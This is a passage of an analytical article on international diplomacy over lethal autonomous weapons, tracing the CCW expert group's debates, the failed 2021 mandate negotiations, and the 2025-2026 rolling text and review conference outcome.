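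Moyes also appealed to existing practice in Article 36's *Statement on ethical considerations on autonomous weapons* (2021). He noted that armed forces do not generally let sentry guns fire at people autonomously, that governments deny using certain new drones in this way, and that some national policies already treat weapons against people and weapons against equipment differently. This suggests that a ban would have required little change from most armed forces at the time, though it does not show that they were willing to give up the option.

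France, the Netherlands and Switzerland questioned whether the ICRC's proposed limits on targets were legally feasible, probably because humanitarian law allows attacks on enemy soldiers and so does not imply a general ban on targeting people. This is a good objection to presenting the ban as an interpretation of existing law, but not to adopting it as a new rule. States banned anti-personnel mines even though existing law allowed some uses of them. Opponents could still weaken the ICRC's case by describing a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon used against people would reliably spare the wounded and those who surrender.

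### Bias, ethics and weapon reviews

In the August draft, Pecsteen warned that data sets "can perpetuate or amplify social biases, including gender and racial bias". Acheson (2021), in *Disrupting denialism*, lists 13 states that supported the passage, including Austria, Brazil, South Africa and Switzerland. India, Russia and the United States opposed it as premature, and India argued that correct programming could remove any bias. Australia, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom wanted more cautious wording. Panama replied that the harm was not theoretical, and Acheson cites policing and border enforcement as examples. Such cases cannot show how large the problem would be in a weapon, but Pecsteen had written only that data sets "can" have this effect, which is hard to dispute. Palestine asked whether the states that wanted more study would stop developing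 the weapons in the meantime.

The ethics addendum responded to delegations that thought the earlier drafts focused too narrowly on law. Sri Lanka, for instance, had asked in August for a commitment not to use morally unacceptable weapons. Article 36 considered the new paragraphs an improvement, but wanted them to recognise that a machine reduces people to objects when it selects them as targets. The United States countered that autonomous weapons could sometimes improve ethical standards by being more accurate and keeping soldiers out of combat. States left the matter for later work.

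Weapon reviews were less controversial. The Group agreed that autonomous weapons pose particular problems for reviewers and that states would benefit from sharing good practice. India found Pecsteen's text too prescriptive. Russia saw no need for a mandatory international procedure and proposed instead that more states join Additional Protocol I, which already requires reviews. France and Germany also wanted to encourage this, so the remaining disagreement was mainly over common standards.

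### Two weapons under three approaches

The table applies the published positions to two example weapons. One is a gun that defends a warship by detecting and shooting down incoming missiles. The other is a hypothetical munition that flies over an area and attacks any person who matches a sensor profile. A commander sets the munition's area and flight time but does not choose the individuals it attacks. No government or organisation itself gave the verdicts in the table.

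| Approach | Ship's anti-missile gun | Munition that attacks people |
|---|---|---|
| France and Germany | States may use it with human control. France might leave it out altogether as an "automated" system. | States may probably use it as a "partially autonomous" weapon, within the limits the commander sets. |
| ICRC | States may use it, with limits on targets, area and time, and with human supervision. | States may not use it, however accurate it is. |
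| Russia | Existing law is enough, and existing systems need no special category. | Existing law is enough, and each state decides how to control it. |

All three approaches allow the gun, so the practical dispute is about the munition. The French–German answer is the least certain, because the outline requires humans to take "critical decisions over the use of force". The munition would be allowed if that means the decision to launch, but no weapon of this kind could be allowed if it means the choice of each victim. France and Germany did not say which they meant, although France describes partially autonomous weapons as able to identify and engage targets, which favours the more permissive reading.

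Russia might also consider the munition outside the scope of the Group's talks, because a human has set its task and so it is arguably not fully autonomous. The official who ordered its use would still be responsible for the result.

### Competing readings of the agreement

In its study of the September 2020 discussions, the campaign group Human Rights Watch found a growing convergence on a treaty that would combine prohibitions with positive obligations. This finding depends partly on a generous inference that a call for meaningful human control is implicit support for banning weapons without it. Human Rights Watch calls the two "effectively equivalent". They may be logically equivalent, but a government can support human control as a goal without accepting a legal ban. Russia later supported "human control", in its broader form, without accepting such a ban.

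Moyes made the more limited claim that delegations had stopped talking past each other by September 2021. After the June online exchange, Moyes (2021) had already noticed a common structure in several joint papers, in *Drawing bold moral lines against autonomy in weapon systems*. He divided delegations into states that wanted a two-tier treaty, states such as France and Germany that wanted two tiers in a political document, and states including India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States that rejected the structure itself. But he did not think they agreed on content. He suspected that some governments would be happy to ban a weapon that could never exist, and he said in the podcast that delegations had attacked Pecsteen's paper from all sides.

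Acheson distinguished convergence from consensus, arguing that most states were converging on regulation while a few used the consensus rule as a veto. Israel, Russia and the United States kept returning to what the Group had already agreed, such as the 11 guiding principles, and some states would have preferred a report that only repeated them. Israel called a mandate to negotiate a treaty a "radical path". Sri Lanka replied that the principles were a starting point and were never meant to be the regulations.

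The discussion had become more focused, as the campaigners said. But France and the Group of Ten could both support a ban on "unacceptable" weapons and still disagree about almost every weapon an army might want to buy. Decisions required consensus, and the older language was the only wording everyone had accepted.

### The same points in the 2025 rolling text

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, contains the wording on which the Group provisionally reached consensus in a later round of talks. That wording remained conditional on agreement about everything else and left open what kind of instrument would result.

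The definition no longer distinguishes between full and partial autonomy. A lethal autonomous weapon system is now one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a human has set the target parameters. Both weapons in the illustration would seem to qualify, although states may still exclude some types of system. India, Israel and Russia kept the word "lethal", but it no longer narrows the definition much, since a system can qualify even when its use kills nobody.

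The drafters combined the rival terms for human control in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To make it more concrete, they wrote that states should ensure that a human assesses the legal obligations, that users can anticipate the effects, and that the system cannot significantly change its mission without human intervention. Other measures include limits on duration, area and the number of attacks, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time or have it disable itself. This is much closer to what Austria and the ICRC wanted in 2021 than to what Russia wanted. But these measures are only recommended, with the word "should", and the outright prohibitions mostly cover weapons and attacks that humanitarian law already forbids.

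The passages on bias, ethics and reviews are cautious. States should prevent and mitigate unintended bias "as much as possible", but the passage does not mention gender or race. Ethical considerations receive "due regard" in a clause about the chain of command. States should review new weapons and significant modifications, but sharing their review practices would be voluntary.

There is no ban on targeting people. The nearest provision would restrict use to "military objects" to protect civilians. The Group's draft report of July 2026 dropped this provision, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC understood it as a limit to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would exclude, for example, a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and is back in civilian use when the weapon strikes. The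 draft report added requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, but asked the parties to restore the limit on objects and add a ban on weapons that target people.

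## How the talks ended in December 2021 and what followed

Pecsteen had one session left, from 2 to 8 December 2021, to turn his paper into recommendations that no party would reject. The session ended without agreement on substance. A week later the Review Conference renewed the talks for 2022 but did not give the Group a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

### A declaration first, an instrument later

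Pecsteen circulated a draft report on 22 November. Bruun explains that Pecsteen wanted the Review Conference first to adopt a political declaration based on the substance of his paper. The Group would then work under a new mandate towards an "instrument". This would give opponents of a treaty a non-binding document and supporters a process that might lead to a binding one.

The exact wording of the proposed mandate is uncertain. Stop Killer Robots, formerly the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, quotes it as "negotiate an instrument" in *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021). In *Good faith and ambition need apply*, Acheson (2021) also describes the 22 November draft as a proposal to start negotiations. Bruun, however, describes the mandate as work towards the adoption of an "instrument on the regulation of weapons systems". She dates her source to November, but her link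 leads to a file labelled the second revision, which Reaching Critical Will dates to 7 December. Pecsteen may therefore have dropped the word "negotiate" during the session to win over opponents.

On the first day, India, Turkey and the United States called Pecsteen's draft declaration premature and too far-reaching, and Russia objected the next day. They wanted a declaration based on language the Group had already agreed, such as the guiding principles. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico replied that such a text would ignore several years of progress. They objected more to this alternative than to Pecsteen's draft, but Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico also said the declaration should be only an interim step. Switzerland, which did not support a treaty, agreed that a declaration should not be the final outcome.

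Most delegations favoured a broader mandate. Brazil, Chile and Mexico, the African Group and what was by then the Group of 11 wanted it to authorise negotiations on a treaty. The United States complained that the word "instrument" already suggested one. The word did not have to mean a treaty, since diplomats also speak of non-binding instruments, but many of its supporters probably hoped for one. Russia and India wanted a "roll-over", meaning the Group would simply renew its 2019 mandate.

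Palestine said that many of the states that called the CCW the only proper forum for autonomous weapons also refused to negotiate about them there.

### How the substance became a Chairperson's summary

After two days of the session, Acheson wrote that most delegations were showing considerable flexibility as they worked through the draft. Pecsteen issued revisions on 6 and 7 December. On 8 December he urged delegations to accept "constructive ambiguity", wording that each side could interpret in its own way. States had agreed the 2019 mandate on much the same basis, but this time the approach failed.

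On that last day, according to Stop Killer Robots, the substantive content was removed from the report. Delegations kept a few paragraphs that Bruun describes as the perceived "absolute minimum". One says that the Group had considered different ways to reflect its deliberations, "but no consensus was reached". Digital Watch notes that the report still mentions the options delegations had presented, including a treaty and a political declaration. Gjorgjinski had left the matter at roughly the same point in April. The report makes no recommendation on a future mandate.

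Pecsteen attached the deleted sections as a Chairperson's summary. SIPRI wrote a year later that he had "no choice" but to issue them under his sole responsibility. The summary recorded what most delegations had been willing to discuss, but no state was bound by it or had to treat it as agreed. Acheson (2021) reports in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* that, at the Review Conference, Russia objected even to references to the summary.

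### The Review Conference and its mandate

The Sixth Review Conference met at the Palais des Nations from 13 to 17 December, with Ambassador Yann Hwang of France as president. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked it for "an ambitious plan", and ICRC President Peter Maurer repeated his organisation's call for prohibitions and strict regulation. But the states had only five days to agree on a mandate, and the Group had made no recommendation on it. They also had other disputes to settle, including one over incendiary weapons.

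Main Committee II, one of the conference's two main committees, handled autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* lists drafts of the committee's report from 14, 16 and 17 December. According to Acheson's account, written on 16 December, the compromise text on the mandate came out of informal consultations and closed-door talks around the committee. Bruun, less precisely, credits the Group, which had closed on 8 December without a compromise. The delegations in the two bodies were largely the same.

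The table compares the mandate they agreed with the 2019 mandate and Pecsteen's proposal.

| Mandate | Central wording | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Recommendations on the "clarification, consideration and development of aspects of the normative and operational framework" | The Group could recommend a treaty, a declaration or nothing new. It could not negotiate a treaty. |
| Pecsteen's proposal, 2021 (not adopted) | "Negotiate an instrument" (Stop Killer Robots), or work towards the adoption of one (Bruun) | The Group would have had to work on a single text. States could have decided later whether to make it binding. |
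| Adopted, December 2021 | "Consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | The Group could discuss and develop proposals, including for a treaty, but did not have to produce any particular document. |

The adopted mandate is a single long sentence, and both sides could find support in the rest of it. The Group was to take into account "the example of existing protocols within the Convention", a phrase that also appears in the record of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). All the existing protocols are treaties, so supporters could argue that the mandate allowed them to propose another, and some of them tabled one in 2022. But the mandate also refers to "other options". The Group was also to build on the recommendations and conclusions in its earlier reports, which favoured the guiding principles over Pecsteen's summary, since the summary was not a conclusion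 of the Group. The mandate was therefore slightly broader than a roll-over, but it is hard to name anything it required that the old one had not.

The conference allotted ten days for 2022, half as many as in 2021, although most delegations had wanted 15 or 20. The Group met on 7–11 March and 25–29 July. It held the last three days of the March session informally and did not adopt its agenda until 25 July, according to its report (UN, 2022).

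### The joint statement on the veto

Sixteen states criticised the use of the consensus rule in what Bruun calls a rare joint statement. They said that those who invoke a veto "should do so responsibly and seldom, and only when ...". The statement was almost certainly made on 17 December. Bruun dates it to the Group's last meeting on 8 December, but the file she links to is dated 17 December, and Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* lists it among that day's concluding remarks, with Switzerland as the speaker.

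Eleven of the signatories were European: Switzerland, Norway and the EU members Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. The others were Brazil, Chile, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. Only six of the 16 appear on the list of 40 countries supporting new law that Human Rights Watch (2021) published three days later. Frustration with the veto therefore extended well beyond the countries that wanted a treaty, to governments that would have accepted much less but did not get that either. The 16 asked only for restraint in using the rule, not for a change to it.

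### Calls to leave the CCW

Before the December session, Human Rights Watch asked states to agree on a negotiating mandate or, if they could not, to commit to starting treaty negotiations elsewhere as soon as possible. After the conference, it said that countries "need to pursue a different avenue" and cited the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions as precedents for an independent process.

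Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* calls the new mandate "shockingly short" of what was needed and describes an external process as likely and apparently the only way forward. It cites encouraging signs that governments might start one. The Austrian foreign minister and New Zealand's disarmament minister had called for new international law, and the new coalition agreements in Norway and Germany promised action, but none of this was an offer to host negotiations. Amnesty International had campaigned with Stop Killer Robots that autumn through an online game, *Escape the Scan*, and a petition against autonomous weapons. During the conference, Hwang received a Stop Killer Robots petition with more than 17,000 signatures, probably the same one.

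Article 36 wrote angrily during the conference that under the CCW's interpretation of consensus "anyone belligerent enough can veto". But it was more positive about the 2021 discussions, which it thought had produced a shared idea of what a regulatory instrument could look like. It thought the most militarised states had resisted for exactly this reason.

Acheson made the fullest case for leaving. She works for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), which runs Reaching Critical Will. She took no comfort in the idea that everyone was equally unhappy with the compromise, because in her view the majority had given in to the few states that wanted no result. She added the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons to the list of agreements that states had reached outside consensus forums. Several governments were nearly as blunt. Austria was not convinced that something was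 better than nothing on such an urgent issue, and warned that such a broad mandate could lead to protracted discussion. Palestine argued that postponement is not neutral, because developers keep working in the meantime. Even so, nearly all the delegations that spoke on 16 December said they would accept the text if there was consensus on it.

The United States defended the process, arguing that disappointment was not the same as failure and that multilateralism meant recognising differences and working until states reached consensus. Acheson replied that in the CCW a few governments instead wore the others down until they got their way. She has a point, since a state that is content with existing law has little reason to compromise. A better argument for the CCW is that it includes the states most likely to build these weapons. A treaty negotiated elsewhere would not bind Russia or the United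 States unless they joined it, and neither has joined any of the three treaties that Acheson cites. Campaigners hope that such a treaty would also put pressure on states that did not join, but this was still only a prediction in 2021.

Human Rights Watch (2022) gave four reasons why the CCW was unlikely to produce a treaty: the parties had no common purpose, they decided by consensus, they had no deadlines, and there were threats to inclusivity. The first two are the most persuasive. The third is less so, because the Group did have a deadline in 2021 and missed it.

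### Who blocked agreement

The evidence is strongest against Russia. It opposed both halves of Pecsteen's offer, and Bruun reports that many delegations considered its opposition a significant obstacle. Acheson reports that Russia also objected at the Review Conference to references to explosive weapons and cluster munitions. A year later, SIPRI blamed "Russia and a handful of other delegations (India and Cuba in particular)" for the failure to adopt a substantive report. Cuba's inclusion is surprising because Human Rights Watch lists it among the countries that wanted new law, but a state could help block the report without opposing a treaty. Cuba may have found Pecsteen's text too permissive.

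Other accounts blame the United States as well as Russia. Arms Control Today's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* argues that both countries used the consensus rule to impede binding restrictions because both had ambitious plans for such weapons, but it names only Russia when it describes how opponents blocked the experts' report. US conduct in December supports a milder version of the charge. The United States called the declaration premature and objected to the word "instrument", but it also proposed two years of work on a code of conduct as an alternative. Human Rights Watch says the proposal received little support.

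Human Rights Watch blames "major military powers" and names Russia, the United States, India and Israel as primarily responsible. India clearly belongs on the list, since it too opposed the draft declaration and wanted the old mandate renewed. Israel opposed a negotiating mandate. The day after the Group's session, Stop Killer Robots named the United Kingdom instead of Israel. The two governments held similar positions, but the published accounts give little detail about what either delegation did to stop the text. "Major military powers" is also too broad, since Human Rights Watch lists China as a treaty supporter, though only for a ban on use, and nobody accused France of blocking the talks.

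The Japan Times (2021) reported that "Japan, the United States and other countries" had blocked progress towards legally binding measures. Japan was sceptical of new rules, but Bruun does not name it among the states that objected to Pecsteen's declaration or mandate, and neither campaign group lists it as a blocker. As a Japanese newspaper, The Japan Times had an obvious reason to put Japan first. Its claim fairly describes who opposed a treaty, but is misleading if it suggests that Japan led the resistance in Geneva.

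These accounts partly disagree because they are about different failures. Russia did the most to strip the report of substance. But a treaty mandate would have failed even without Russia's opposition, because the United States, India and Israel did not want one either. If Russia had given way, the result would most likely have been a cautious declaration and a somewhat broader mandate.

### The Seventh Review Conference in 2026

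The parties moved slowly towards Pecsteen's proposal. In November 2023 they asked the Group to formulate elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature, according to the UN's *Final report* (2025). In October 2026 Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair Main Committee II at the next Review Conference, proposed treaty negotiations. They would take 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 and produce a draft protocol by the end, Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

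The conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. It had counted 68 in 2021, and the 98 were a large majority of the 128 states taking part. The conference still did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how supporters gave up one phrase after another on the final night. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was still a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they had been removed by half past three.

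Early on Saturday 21 November 2026, a few hours after the conference was due to end, states decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said they would start drafting it over the next two years (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026). The decision does not settle whether the instrument will be binding.

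Reports, including CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), again blamed both Russia and the United States. Løvold also holds both responsible for weakening the text, although the specific objections he describes from the last night came from Russia. The mandate now included the word "instrument", which the United States had resisted in 2021, but not "negotiate".
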